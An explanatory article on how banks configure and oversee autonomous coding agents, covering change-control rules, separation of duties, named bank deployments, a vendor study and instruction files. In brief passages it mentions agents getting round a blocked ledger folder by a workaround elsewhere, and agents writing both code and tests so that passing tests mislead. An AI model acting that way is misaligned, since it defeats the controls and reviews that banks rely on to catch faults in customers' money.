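# Autonomous software-engineering agents in banks and large firms: configuration, human oversight and documented risks

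## What a software-engineering agent does and how a bank changes its software

A software-engineering agent, or coding agent, is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line and a test runner. A person describes the task, such as repairing a fault or adding a feature, in ordinary language. The agent finds the relevant code, changes it, tests the change and submits the result for approval. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor reached ordinary software teams in the first half of 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of these agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of the projects had used one by February 2026.

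Banks and other large firms have adopted the same tools, under rules that don't apply to hobby projects. Most public information about what happens inside the banks comes from company statements and unnamed sources. It is easier to establish how the tools work and what rules govern changes to bank software, because researchers have described the tools and regulators have published the rules.

### The working loop

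A coding agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a program itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, does this for it. Robbes and colleagues describe how the two interact. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a request for a tool or a signal that the task is complete. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record of everything so far and sends the record back to the model, which replies again in the same way.

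The mechanism is small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of Ark, a research prototype, in 18 lines of code, including a cap on the number of rounds. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model, but the harness controls which tools the agent has and which of them need a person's permission. A developer can choose to approve every edit and command, or set the harness to accept them all and come back when the work is finished.

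In a programming task, the rounds usually follow a similar order. The agent searches and reads the code, drafts a plan, edits files and runs the tests. When a test fails, the error message becomes part of the next round's input and the model produces a correction. Many agents finish by opening a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that is submitted for checks and review before it is merged, or accepted, into the main code. The main code is in a repository, which stores a program's code and the history of its changes.

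Code completion, an older kind of AI programming tool, suggests the next line or block while a person types, and nothing enters the program until that person accepts the suggestion. Kang (2026) observes in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* that this made oversight implicit, since using the tool already meant checking its suggestions, at least in principle. An agent, by contrast, may edit a dozen files before anyone looks. Developers then inspect, refine and integrate the finished contribution, according to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), so they check a whole change rather than a single line.

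### A date filter, from request to release

Suppose customers of a bank's mobile app want to narrow their list of transactions to a period, such as March. This type of work is common. Robbes and colleagues examined a sample of agent-assisted changes by hand and found mostly new features and fixes.

The change begins as a written request. Whoever is in charge of the app can reject it or send it back for being vague. This one is vague because it doesn't say which date the filter should use. A card payment has the date the customer paid and the date the bank booked it, often a day or two later. Someone has to specify which to use. If nobody does, the agent may well pick one and carry on.

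An engineer gives the task to the agent, which works on a copy of the repository in a sandbox. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run code without reaching other systems. The agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to fetch the copy and submit its work. It needs no credential for production, the live systems that customers and staff depend on. The agent finds the code behind the transaction list and sees that the screen requests its data from a server. Its plan has four parts: two date fields on the screen, two dates in the message to the server, one more condition in the database query, and tests. The team can configure the agent to stop here until an engineer approves the plan.

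The agent then edits the code and runs the tests for the first time. One test fails because the new code treats "31 March" as the first instant of that day, so a payment from that afternoon is missing from the list for March. The harness returns the error message to the model, which rewrites the condition, and the test passes. Throughout this stage, the engineer can interrupt, the harness can hold a sensitive command until someone allows it, and the cap on rounds ends a run that is making no progress.

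These tests should not use real customers' payments. Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out the EU's detailed rules on technology risk in financial firms, allows production data in test environments only if it is anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. Exceptions need approval and must be brief.

Passing tests are weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent wrote both the code and the tests. If the agent used the booking date in both when the bank meant the payment date, the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

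The agent now opens its pull request, which shows each line it has added or removed. This starts the delivery pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release code. The pipeline assembles the app, scans the new code for security weaknesses and runs the bank's own tests, including regression tests, which check that a change has not broken features that worked before. The bank can set the pipeline so that any failure blocks the merge. EU law requires a bank to test the source code of its own software both statically (examining the code as written) and dynamically (examining it as it runs) before the software goes into production.

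Next, in code review, a person or program other than the author examines the pull request. A reviewing engineer can approve the date filter, ask for changes or reject it. The engineer may be the first person since the original request who could notice that the filter uses the wrong date.

Banks also require separation of duties, which means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Article 17 of the EU regulation requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. The official reasoning, which Springlex's *ICT change management* (2024) reprints beside the article, is that separation prevents conflicts of interest and keeps the evaluation objective. On a plain reading of the article, an engineer who assigns a task to an agent has requested the change, so somebody else should approve the agent's pull request, even though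 the engineer wrote none of the code. Kang proposes a similar rule for agents, under which an agent that generates code can never approve its own deployment.

After the merge, the filter is part of the main code, but customers still see the old app until the bank separately decides to release the change. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, describes the usual process. A change ticket is a formal proposal to alter a system. For high-risk changes, firms convene a change advisory board, a committee that assesses, authorises and schedules changes and can refuse them. A date filter would rarely go to the board. Kang uses a fictional bank as an example and rates a similar change to a mobile-banking screen as customer-facing but fully reversible. Under that scheme, the agent builds and tests the change alone,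 and a person approves the release.

The release can be gradual. In a canary deployment, the old and new versions run side by side, and the new one receives perhaps a tenth of the traffic at first and more as confidence grows. If the transaction list starts coming up empty, the staff on duty or an automated monitor can halt the release and trigger a rollback to the old version. A faulty date filter does little lasting harm once it is rolled back. Other changes can do more, because a rollback restores the old code but does not retrieve a payment that the new code has already sent to the wrong account.

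### Why banks control changes tightly

Code in a bank moves money, and a faulty line can affect every customer whose account it processes. An error in an interest calculation, for example, can reach all accounts of one type in a single night. Supervisors classify such events as operational risk. The Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, defines this in its guidelines *Operational risk* (2026) as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from outside events. The definition includes legal risk.

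The systems are also old and tied together. Over 90 per cent of the firms in the FCA's review relied to some degree on legacy technology, meaning outdated systems still in use. Firms have patched many of these systems over years and run them alongside newer ones, which makes it hard to tell what a change will affect. The transaction list in the example may draw on a modern server that queries a much older ledger, and a filter that requests ten years of payments could slow that ledger for everyone.

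The FCA found that a sample of financial firms made more than a million production changes in 2019, before coding agents were in use. Only 1.6 per cent of these changes caused an incident, but that still amounted to more than 13,700 incidents, and firms averaged 80 that customers could notice. Changes caused 7.4 per cent of all customer-facing incidents but 24 per cent of those that firms classed as high severity.

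The average firm in the sample made 35,000 changes in the year, which at a failure rate of 1.6 per cent means about 560 incidents. If a firm used agents to double its changes, it would have to halve its failure rate to keep the number of incidents the same. However, firms in the review that made small, frequent releases had better results than firms with long release cycles, and an agent can produce many small changes. This is only a correlation, from a main sample of 23 firms, and it may be that well-run firms are the ones able to release often.

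Years before agents wrote any code, approval by a change advisory board was an uncertain sign of scrutiny. In the FCA's review, these boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes before them, and at some firms the board did not reject one all year. Yet 3.8 per cent of major changes caused incidents, more than twice the rate for changes in general. The approval rate may have been high because boards improved proposals before voting and teams withheld bad ones, but the FCA suspected that many boards did more to schedule changes than to examine them.

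Banks must also be able to reconstruct a change afterwards. The EU regulation requires firms to document a change's purpose, scope, timing and expected outcome, and to prepare fall-back procedures in case it fails. Emergency repairs can skip some steps before release, but firms must still document and assess them once they are live. Access rules also help firms trace changes by requiring them to limit shared accounts and be able to identify who did what in their systems. American supervisors examine similar practices. The credit-union regulator NCUA (2024) announced a handbook under which examiners assess how firms manage change and how their systems connect with those of their suppliers.

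Responsibility inside the bank follows a scheme called the three lines of defence, which the Basel Committee expects banks to apply to all operational risk, technology included:

- The first line is the business unit that owns the work. For the date filter this is the app team, which has to identify the risks of its changes, set up controls against them and report what the controls miss.
- The second line is an independent risk function, usually drawing on compliance, legal and technology staff. It forms its own view of whether the first line's controls work, and challenges them.
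- The third line is independent assurance, typically the internal auditors, who review how both of the others have designed and carried out their part.

*Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, states that a bank's change-management policy should allocate roles along these same lines. In practice, the risk staff in the second line and the auditors in the third would seldom read the date filter's pull request. The risk staff would ask whether the rules for such pull requests are adequate, and the auditors might select the filter from a year's changes and check who approved it and on what evidence.

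### How capable the agents were in 2026

Results on coding tools go out of date quickly. A well-known trial by Becker and colleagues found that developers were 19 per cent slower with an AI tool, but Robbes and colleagues point out that the trial used an early-2025 agent with limited abilities and that the developers worked with it interactively.

A more recent measure is the 50% time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post of 5 March by a METR staff member (Cotra, 2026), gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon of its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. According to METR (2026), the horizon had doubled roughly every 131 days since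 2023.

The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contains few very long tasks and the human times for those are often estimates. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

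By 20 November 2026 METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models kept improving on tasks a program can check, such as coding, but remained weaker at work that called for judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The date filter might take an engineer an afternoon, well within the March horizon, but it involves both kinds of work. A test can confirm that the list for March includes the 31st, but it can't establish which date the bank had in mind.

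A 50 per cent success rate is a low bar for software that handles other people's money. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real company work than the benchmark suggests. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Working on a bank's old, interlinked code is probably more like these companies' daily work than like solving self-contained test problems.

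## What banks and large firms have deployed

Several large banks now use AI on code of this kind, but executives who describe the results in interviews rarely give a baseline for the gains they quote. They also tend to use "AI tools" to mean agents, older coding assistants or both, so it can be hard to tell what a bank has deployed and whether it is a trial or part of everyday work.

### Goldman Sachs and Devin

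Goldman Sachs began with simpler tools. In June 2024 it was about to finish giving thousands of developers its first generative AI tool, a code-writing tool, according to Mint's *Goldman Sachs deploys its first generative AI tool across the firm*. The bank ran all its generative AI through one internal platform and banned ChatGPT. Marco Argenti, the chief information officer, conceded that this might have slowed the bank at first, and he had to resist colleagues who wanted to move faster. Finextra's *Goldman adopts measured approach to roll out of AI* reports that the assistants he gave engineers included GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist.

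In July 2025 the bank announced that it would use Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. Fore (2025), in *Goldman Sachs doesn’t have to hire a $180,000 software engineer*, reported that Goldman planned to run hundreds of instances of Devin (running copies, each with its own task), and perhaps eventually thousands, alongside nearly 12,000 human engineers. Argenti expected engineers to describe problems clearly, turn them into prompts and supervise the agents' work. Later that month, Cognition's president, Russell Kaplan, told Argenti in an interview published by Goldman Sachs (2025) that agents could complete complex tasks autonomously, which is a vendor's claim about its own product.

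Goldman Sachs planned to use hundreds of instances of Devin. A profile from the following year, American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*, still describes the work as a pilot and gives no number of instances.

Goldman also hoped that Devin would improve productivity by up to three or four times the rate of previous AI tools, presumably assistants such as Copilot. The more natural reading is that Devin would multiply the gain from those tools, not that engineers would do three or four times as much work. If an assistant had saved an engineer 5 hours in every 100, Devin would save 15 to 20.

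By 2026 Argenti was reporting efficiency gains of "up to 20%". The American Banker profile gives this figure after its account of the Devin pilot, but it doesn't attribute the gain to Devin or explain how the bank measured it. Goldman's engineers had several other AI tools by then, including Claude Code, so the figure may reflect the combined effect of all these tools, including Devin. "Up to" also suggests that 20% was the best result rather than the average.

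The forecast therefore cannot be checked. A 20 per cent gain from Devin alone would match it if the earlier tools had delivered about 5 to 7 per cent, but would fall well short if they had delivered 10 per cent.

The bank has also changed how it measures success. According to Finextra, Argenti judged the earlier assistants by how often engineers used them and how much of the suggested code they accepted. An acceptance rate makes sense for a tool that suggests a few lines at a time, but it is less informative for an agent that submits a whole change. By May 2026 he preferred to measure how quickly a team gets from an idea to a working feature. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Goldman Sachs’ tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn’t useful*, reports his view that the effect shows up as a rapidly shrinking backlog. A shrinking backlog is closer to what the bank wants from its engineers,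 although a backlog also shrinks when fewer requests come in or a team does the easy ones first.

Some firms outside banking track individual use of AI tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google has started to evaluate some software engineers partly on their use of these tools, at their managers' discretion. The consulting firm Accenture requires fluency in AI for promotion. Such policies encourage adoption, but they can reward an engineer for using an agent on a task that would have been quicker to do by hand.

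### Who may use the tools

In July 2026 Argenti was still praising "vibe coding" by Goldman's traders and bankers. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI system, often with little attention to the code. These employees built their own software and passed it to the bank's engineers to improve. In October the bank updated its internal guidance to limit Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers.

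Bloomberg News saw the guidance and broke the story. NDTV ran it as *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, and PYMNTS, a payments news site, covered it on 2 November. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the restriction does not apply to "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering.

Goldman's spokesman, Nick Carcaterra, described the decision as the normal end of an experiment. He said the bank tries out tools across the firm, weighs factors such as productivity and risk management, and then gives the tools to the people best suited to use them long term. Another unnamed source described frustration among traders, who had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model changes in the market and produce text and graphics.

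Goldman has not published the review behind its decision, but there is a reasonable case for the decision. A program that a trader builds may influence a trade without going through the tests and separate approval that an engineer's change goes through. If the program mishandles a position, the trader may not have the training to find the error. An unnamed technology executive quoted in Norman's *AI in banks?* predicted "horror stories" and said that people who use AI to build their own software "are going to trip up".

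The traders also have reasons to write their own programs, since they know what they need and a small tool for one desk may wait a long time in an engineering team's backlog. As a compromise, they could send their programs to engineers, who could see what was wanted and make the code safe. This also left engineers repairing a stream of code they had not designed. The bank may have included this work in what it meant by productivity, though its spokesman did not say so.

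BNY, a New York bank that looks after investors' assets, lets staff build on a central platform called Eliza. According to PYMNTS, the bank runs more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions" on it. Argenti argued for this kind of design in 2024, when he defended Goldman's own platform. He said that developers don't have to start afresh with each application because the safeguards are already in place, and that controls in the platform stop a model from showing employees data they shouldn't see.

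A central platform may be a good answer to the problem of the trader's private program, since the bank at least knows the program exists. But the count of 400 AI-enabled solutions is weak evidence about coding agents, because a solution could be an assistant that summarises documents. The count also doesn't show how many people use each one. Finadium's *Evident*, which summarises work by the research firm of that name, notes that BNY and Capital One keep humans in the loop at every step, even when they launch agentic tools.

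PYMNTS reports that MUFG, the Japanese banking group, built an in-house alternative to Claude Code. A bank might do this to keep control of its data, to change models without retraining its staff, or to support old programming languages that outside products handle poorly. But the bank must then maintain the tool and keep up with suppliers that release new versions every few months.

However, MUFG's main bank also uses the outside product, Claude Code, for software development, according to a 2 December 2026 announcement by the Japanese arm of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The bank reaches it through Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives firms access to AI models inside Amazon's cloud. According to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026), the bank set up its Bedrock environment to meet strict data-privacy requirements and its own security rules.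 This gives the bank some of the control of an in-house tool without the work of building one.

Other MUFG projects are at earlier stages:

- The bank's technology subsidiary has tested agents on code for the core banking system, which holds accounts and processes transactions. The system's architecture dates from 1987, and the parts that the bank developed itself run to about 150 million lines. The agents wrote PL/I, a programming language from the 1960s. DeveloperZine's *1億5,000万ステップの勘定系をどう変えるか？* reports that the test ran into limits on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.
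- In July 2026 the bank and the subsidiary announced a partnership with Red Hat and IBM Japan. Its aim is to apply AI-driven development in earnest across the bank's financial systems, according to クラウド Watch's *三菱UFJ銀行、レッドハット、日本IBMなど4社、AI駆動型開発の金融システムへの適用に向けた戦略的パートナーシップを締結* (2026). This is a plan, and the July announcement does not show that agents already work on all those systems.
- With AWS, the bank has built agents that extract business processes from thousands of pages of documents. It intends to extend them so that they write test scenarios for software projects. The AWS announcement puts the reduction in human work at 90 per cent per case. That is a vendor's figure, and it concerns the analysis of documents rather than the writing of code.

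Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they commit to a repository, according to PYMNTS. In June 2026 the bank had about 9,000 technology employees in India, or 45 per cent of its technology staff worldwide. This implies a total of around 20,000, of whom perhaps three-quarters have an assistant. Some of these assistants may only suggest code, and the 15,000 figure is not a count of developers who delegate whole tasks to agents. The bank has also built an internal platform, ADA, to develop and monitor AI agents of all kinds.

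An advantage of giving the tools to everyone who already writes code is that these people work under the bank's existing rules for changing software, and each change still has a named developer behind it. This makes clear who is to blame for a fault, but it does not ensure that the developer read the code closely enough to catch it.

### The cost of wide access

Cost also affects access to agents. AI suppliers are moving from subscriptions to token-based pricing, and long agent tasks use many tokens because the record sent to the model grows with every round. Deutsche Bank gives each engineer a quota. Denis Roux, chief information officer of its investment bank, said in Business Standard's *AI accelerating projects, clearing work backlogs* that engineers can ask for more but have to demonstrate the value of their use. He said he wants them to keep going, but the bank also wants a return.

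JPMorgan said in July 2026 that it wanted employees to work out which model suits which purpose, so that they don't use the most expensive one to summarise an analyst's report. CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*, a Reuters interview, puts JPMorgan's technology budget at $20 billion for 2026 alone. Deutsche Bank plans to spend more than €2.5 billion between 2026 and 2028, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

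A token quota could discourage waste, but it might also lead engineers who are running short to take less care, for example by asking the agent for fewer tests or skipping a second attempt. Deutsche Bank says it monitors patterns of use and doesn't want to slow people down.

### What the firms claim to have gained

Roux also said that work that used to take two years at Deutsche Bank now takes three to six months, and that teams clear backlogs in weeks instead of months. Taken literally, the project figures imply that work is four to eight times as fast. But he declined to quantify the overall effect, and a few striking projects don't show whether other work sped up.

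Citigroup has said that AI now develops products at lower cost and up to 40 per cent faster, according to the Reuters interview carried by CNA. Developing a bank product can involve design and legal work as well as code, so this figure may not measure the same thing as Goldman's 20 per cent.

Projects can also speed up for reasons other than coding agents. According to Mint, Argenti said in 2024 that Goldman's developers had cut the time to build generative AI applications from months to weeks. He credited the shared platform, which let them reuse parts of earlier applications. A bank that introduces a platform and coding agents in the same year could easily credit the agents with time the platform saved.

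### Zafin's study of its own code

A more detailed account comes from Zafin, a Toronto company whose software sets prices for banking products. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 feature requests in two of the company's live products. The researchers all work for Zafin, and they studied AIOS, Zafin's own platform for managing AI agents.

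Thirty of the requests concerned a pricing engine that is written mainly in Java and can process hundreds of millions of accounts. The other 19 concerned an application in which bankers negotiate deals with clients. This application is also large, but it is less complex and consists mostly of screens. For each request, a product manager described the desired outcome in the customer's terms. The agents then worked through a fixed sequence of steps, and people could review the request, the plan and the result at points along the way. An agent that found something ambiguous could ask a question and wait for an answer. In the date-filter example, the agent should have asked which date the bank meant.

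The developers estimated how much effort the agents had saved, from design to production, and their team leaders checked the estimates. The researchers also counted interventions, in which a person had to steer or correct the work, and cycles, the rounds of agent and human work that each request needed. Daya and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Pricing engine | Negotiation application | All requests |
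|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Mean estimated effort saved | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Median estimated effort saved | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Mean human interventions | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Median human interventions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cycles | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Median cycles | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The agents seem to have helped much more with the simpler application. Requests for the negotiation application took a median of 4 cycles and a mean of 9.4, so a few must have taken many more. People remained involved in nearly every case. The intervention counts are probably more reliable than the savings figures, because they require less guesswork.

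The savings depend on how long the work would have taken without agents, which nobody observed. If developers estimate that a request would have taken ten days by hand, and it took 6.2 days with the agents, the estimated saving is 38 per cent. If the request would actually have taken eight days, the saving drops to 22.5 per cent, and if it would have taken six, the agents slightly slowed the work down. The 76 per cent figure is less sensitive to such errors. It corresponds to 2.4 days instead of ten, and the saving would still be 70 per cent if the work would have taken eight days by hand.

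Developers are known to misjudge how AI tools affect their speed. Those in the trial by Becker and colleagues believed that the AI tool had made them faster, when it had slowed them down. Zafin's developers also knew that the agents had done the work, and their employer sells the system they were judging. This doesn't prove that they exaggerated the benefit, and the design can't show whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

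Daya and colleagues also did not measure faults or how easy the new code would be to maintain. A feature that took two days to build and five more to repair after release would still count as a large saving if the repairs came after the estimate. They recorded the total time each request took but don't report it. They state that all the security and audit controls stayed intact, but don't describe any test of whether an agent could get round them.

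The researchers acknowledge much of this. They say that their results are descriptive and do not establish a causal gain. But they also write that governed agents increase a firm's capacity "without compromising control", which is more than the study can support.

They reasonably argue that building each feature twice, with and without agents, would be impractical in live software. But Zafin could have randomly assigned each request to a team working with agents or one working without them, then recorded the hours spent and counted faults over the following months. With only 49 requests, the result would have been imprecise, but a difference as large as the one reported for the negotiation application should have been visible.

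### Doubts about adoption

In *An agentic bank?*, an article on the financial news site Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to treat banks' claims of AI adoption with some skepticism, because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. Both problems apply to the deployments at these banks. BNY counts solutions, Deutsche Bank counts developers with assistants, and Goldman quotes an efficiency gain without publishing how it was measured, so nobody can rank the three by how much they use coding agents.

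Surveys suggest that full deployment is less common than the publicity implies. In an American Banker survey, 70 per cent of banking leaders expected agentic AI to have a significant or game-changing impact on the industry. Only 18 per cent said their bank was actively deploying it, and another 33 per cent were running pilots, according to EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*. SoundHound AI, a vendor, commissioned the survey. It covered agents of every kind, including those for customer service and fraud, so the share of banks with coding agents could be higher or lower.

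Firms that use or pilot AI agents remain cautious about giving them access to systems. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey of chief financial officers at such firms, 43 per cent would grant agents moderate access with human approval, and none would allow full access.

Banks also have a motive to sound advanced. At a conference in Copenhagen hosted by the banking-software company Temenos, Norman heard one industry leader call AI "a game of marketing". Another complained that any company can say it uses AI and see its share price rise, while people who understand the subject want evidence of savings. Goldman also earns money as lead underwriter of the stock-market flotation of Anthropic, which makes a tool that Goldman's engineers use. This is another reason to want the method behind Goldman's productivity figure, though it doesn't make the figure false.

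The critics in Copenhagen were also anonymous, and their general complaints about marketing are not evidence that any particular bank has exaggerated. The executives who spoke to Evident, also anonymously, were more specific about what holds agents back. One said the bank's risk team was already fully occupied with stopping staff from giving AI too much access to sensitive data or clients' money. Another found that agents become harder to monitor as their tasks grow more complex, which would be a problem if a regulator asked why one had gone wrong. A third had struggled most with connecting agents to the bank's mainframes, the large central computers that run many of its oldest systems.

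## How a general agent is adapted to one firm

A coding agent comes with broad programming knowledge but no information about the firm that bought it, such as which team owns the bank's ledger or why a certain query may only run at night. Unless someone writes this information down for the agent, every session starts without it, and the agent may repeat a mistake that an engineer corrected the day before.

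Firms adapt a general agent mostly by adding text and tools around a model they leave unchanged. They configure it in layers: the choice and hosting of the model, the firm's standing instructions, an instruction file in each repository, skills, search over internal documents, and the tools the agent may call. The public evidence on banks comes mainly from interviews with Goldman's Argenti. Engineers at a Brazilian technology company have described their own agent in more detail, and the measurements of whether configuration helps come from open-source projects.

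### The model and where it runs

Goldman once considered adapting the model itself. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Argenti had suggested "ChatGS", a language model trained on everything the company knew. By October he doubted that the bank needed to start from scratch. Instead, it would connect its own platform to existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, according to Fortune (2024). This approach is easier to maintain because an engineer can correct a text file in a minute when a coding standard changes, whereas a model trained on the old standard needs more training.

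The choice of model affects how well the agent reasons and how much each task costs. Hosting determines where the firm's code goes when the harness sends it to the model, which is why MUFG's main bank uses Claude Code through its own environment on Amazon Bedrock. Goldman uses a "model gateway", a central service that picks a model for each request by weighing quality against cost. In Bloomberg's *Goldman CIO Marco Argenti on the Warp-Speed Improvements in AI* (2026), Argenti said that a cheap model on the bank's own premises can answer a question about the weather, for example. He wanted a central team to manage cost so that developers wouldn't limit their own use. Deutsche Bank's token quotas leave engineers to manage some of the cost.

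A gateway can send a request to a cheaper model because the request looks simple when it isn't. "Add a date filter" is ambiguous if a payment has two dates, and a cheaper model may be less likely to respond with a clarifying question. The firm may also have to use different models in different places. NDTV reports that Goldman restricted its Hong Kong staff's use of Claude earlier in 2026. Instructions that work well with one model may work less well with another, so a firm that switches models should retest its other layers.

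### Standing instructions and instruction files

A firm's standing instructions apply to every session, whichever repository the agent is working in. They might list the approved programming languages, forbid credentials in code and specify how to describe a change. But a rule that suits a mobile app may be wrong for a ledger from the 1980s. The instructions also add to the cost of every round.

An instruction file does the same job for one repository. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, searched for such files under the names that different products use, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, .cursorrules for Cursor and AGENTS.md for a file that several tools can share. A team that runs a payments service might write this one, which is invented:

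```
# Payments service: instructions for coding agents

1. Store amounts as whole pence. Never use floating-point numbers.
2. "Payment date" is the day the customer paid. "Booking date" is
   the day the bank recorded it. Customer screens use payment date.
3. Run all tests before opening a pull request.
4. Do not change anything in ledger/. The ledger team owns it.
5. Never write account numbers to the logs.
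6. A retry must not send the same payment twice.
7. Keep changes small. Ask if a request is unclear.
```

Line 2 would have answered the question in the date-filter example. Line 1 is there because floating-point numbers represent most decimal fractions only approximately, so sums of money can be off by a penny.

To the model, all seven lines are text that makes some replies likelier than others. Some of them can also have software behind them, which works whether or not the model follows the instruction:

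| Line | What software can enforce | What still depends on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whole pence | A code scanner can reject floating-point types in known money fields | Money in fields the scanner doesn't recognise |
| 2. Two dates | Very little, unless a person who knows the rule writes a test | Using the right date in each new feature |
| 3. Run the tests | The delivery pipeline runs them anyway and blocks the merge if one fails | Finding the failure early |
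| 4. Leave the ledger alone | The repository can refuse changes to that folder without the ledger team's approval | Not building a workaround elsewhere |
| 5. No account numbers in logs | A scanner can look for them in the logs of test runs | Cases that the tests never reach |
| 6. No double payments | A test can send one request twice and count the payments | Failures that nobody thought to test |
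| 7. Small changes, questions | The pipeline can cap the number of changed lines | Recognising that a request is unclear |

According to *Goldman's Marco Argenti* (Constantin, 2026), Goldman assumes that its models will make mistakes and builds its systems to allow for them. The bank should therefore back any rule that must not be broken with a check outside the agent's instruction file. The file is better suited to information the agent couldn't otherwise know, such as what the bank means by "payment date".

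Instruction files can become outdated. If the ledger team renames its folder, line 4 will be wrong, and a block on the old folder name will stop working too. Instructions can also contradict each other. The firm's standing instructions might require every service to log the account number for audit, while line 5 forbids it. Unless someone has specified which text takes precedence, the model has to follow one, and it may follow the other next time. The model may also fail to follow a clear instruction, especially late in a long session, when thousands of lines of code and test output separate the rule from the next edit.

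Outdated AI configuration files are probably common. In the company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues followed between January 2025 and February 2026, teams committed 73.8 per cent of these files once and never changed them. Some of the unchanged files were still new when the study ended, and a correct file needs no changes. But the code around them kept changing, so it is unlikely that all of them stayed accurate.

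### Skills and Goldman's unwritten rules

An instruction file tells the agent how to behave, while a skill explains how to do a particular job, such as moving a database to a new structure. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe a typical skill as a guide of 200 to 600 lines that covers when to use it, the steps, unusual cases and how to check the result. A payments team could have a skill for adding a new type of payment. The agent would load it only for that job, so it can be much longer than an instruction file, which is loaded for every task.

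This adds another way to fail, because the agent has to recognise that the skill applies. If the skill is labelled "use when adding a payment type" and the request is to "support instant transfers", the agent may never open the skill. An outdated skill can also do more harm than an outdated rule, since the agent may follow every step correctly and produce a neat change that doesn't fit how the system now works.

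Goldman is trying to write its engineers' knowledge into skills for its agents. The agents can already write clean code, but the bank also wants them to respect its data standards and security protocols and to follow the "engineering tenets" its developers share. Otherwise their programs may not fit the bank's architecture, and other engineers will struggle to maintain them. eFinancialCareers' *Goldman Sachs AI agents are difficult to turn into Goldman Sachs bankers* reports that the bank interviews its best engineers and analyses their output to find material for the skills. Argenti says "the unwritten rules are the ones that are actually harder to capture". According to The Stack, he also said on a Goldman podcast that training agents to fit a company's culture is one of the big challenges facing organisations.

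It makes sense to use both interviews and past pull requests. An experienced engineer may follow a rule for years without thinking of it as a rule, so an interview would miss it, but it might show up in a hundred of her pull requests. The pull requests, however, don't always explain the reason for it. Suppose good engineers at a bank always split large queries into batches because the old ledger couldn't cope with them. If the bank has since replaced the ledger, a skill based on their past work would preserve the batching after it had stopped being useful, and an interview could catch that.

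The best engineers may also disagree. Somebody then has to decide which practice the bank will adopt, and writing it down creates a new standard instead of recording an existing one. The document could also be useful to human recruits.

None of these reports gives results from an evaluation of the skills. Constantin reports that Goldman now judges AI by project outcomes, such as a team finishing a three-month project in two months. That is a sensible measure for the bank's overall investment, but it can't separate the effect of the skills from that of better models or more practice. eFinancialCareers reports that developers also spend more and more time guiding the agents directly, and this guidance may achieve some of what the skills are meant to achieve. A direct test would be to run an agent on the same past tasks with and without a skill, and have engineers judge the results without knowing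 which was which.

### Search over internal documents

No team can put everything an agent might need into files that it reads in advance, so many firms let their AI systems search internal documents and data during a task. An agent working on the date filter could look up the design of the transaction list, find out which team runs the ledger and read why an earlier attempt failed.

Goldman has connected hundreds of data sources to its internal AI assistant, which 47,000 people can use, mainly for questions about markets and clients. Argenti told Bloomberg that the quality of the assistant's answers depends largely on the quality of the data, and that the bank puts a lot of work into making its data understandable to the AI. Data quality matters at least as much for coding agents, because an agent may build on an outdated answer that a banker might have noticed, and leave the error several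 files deep.

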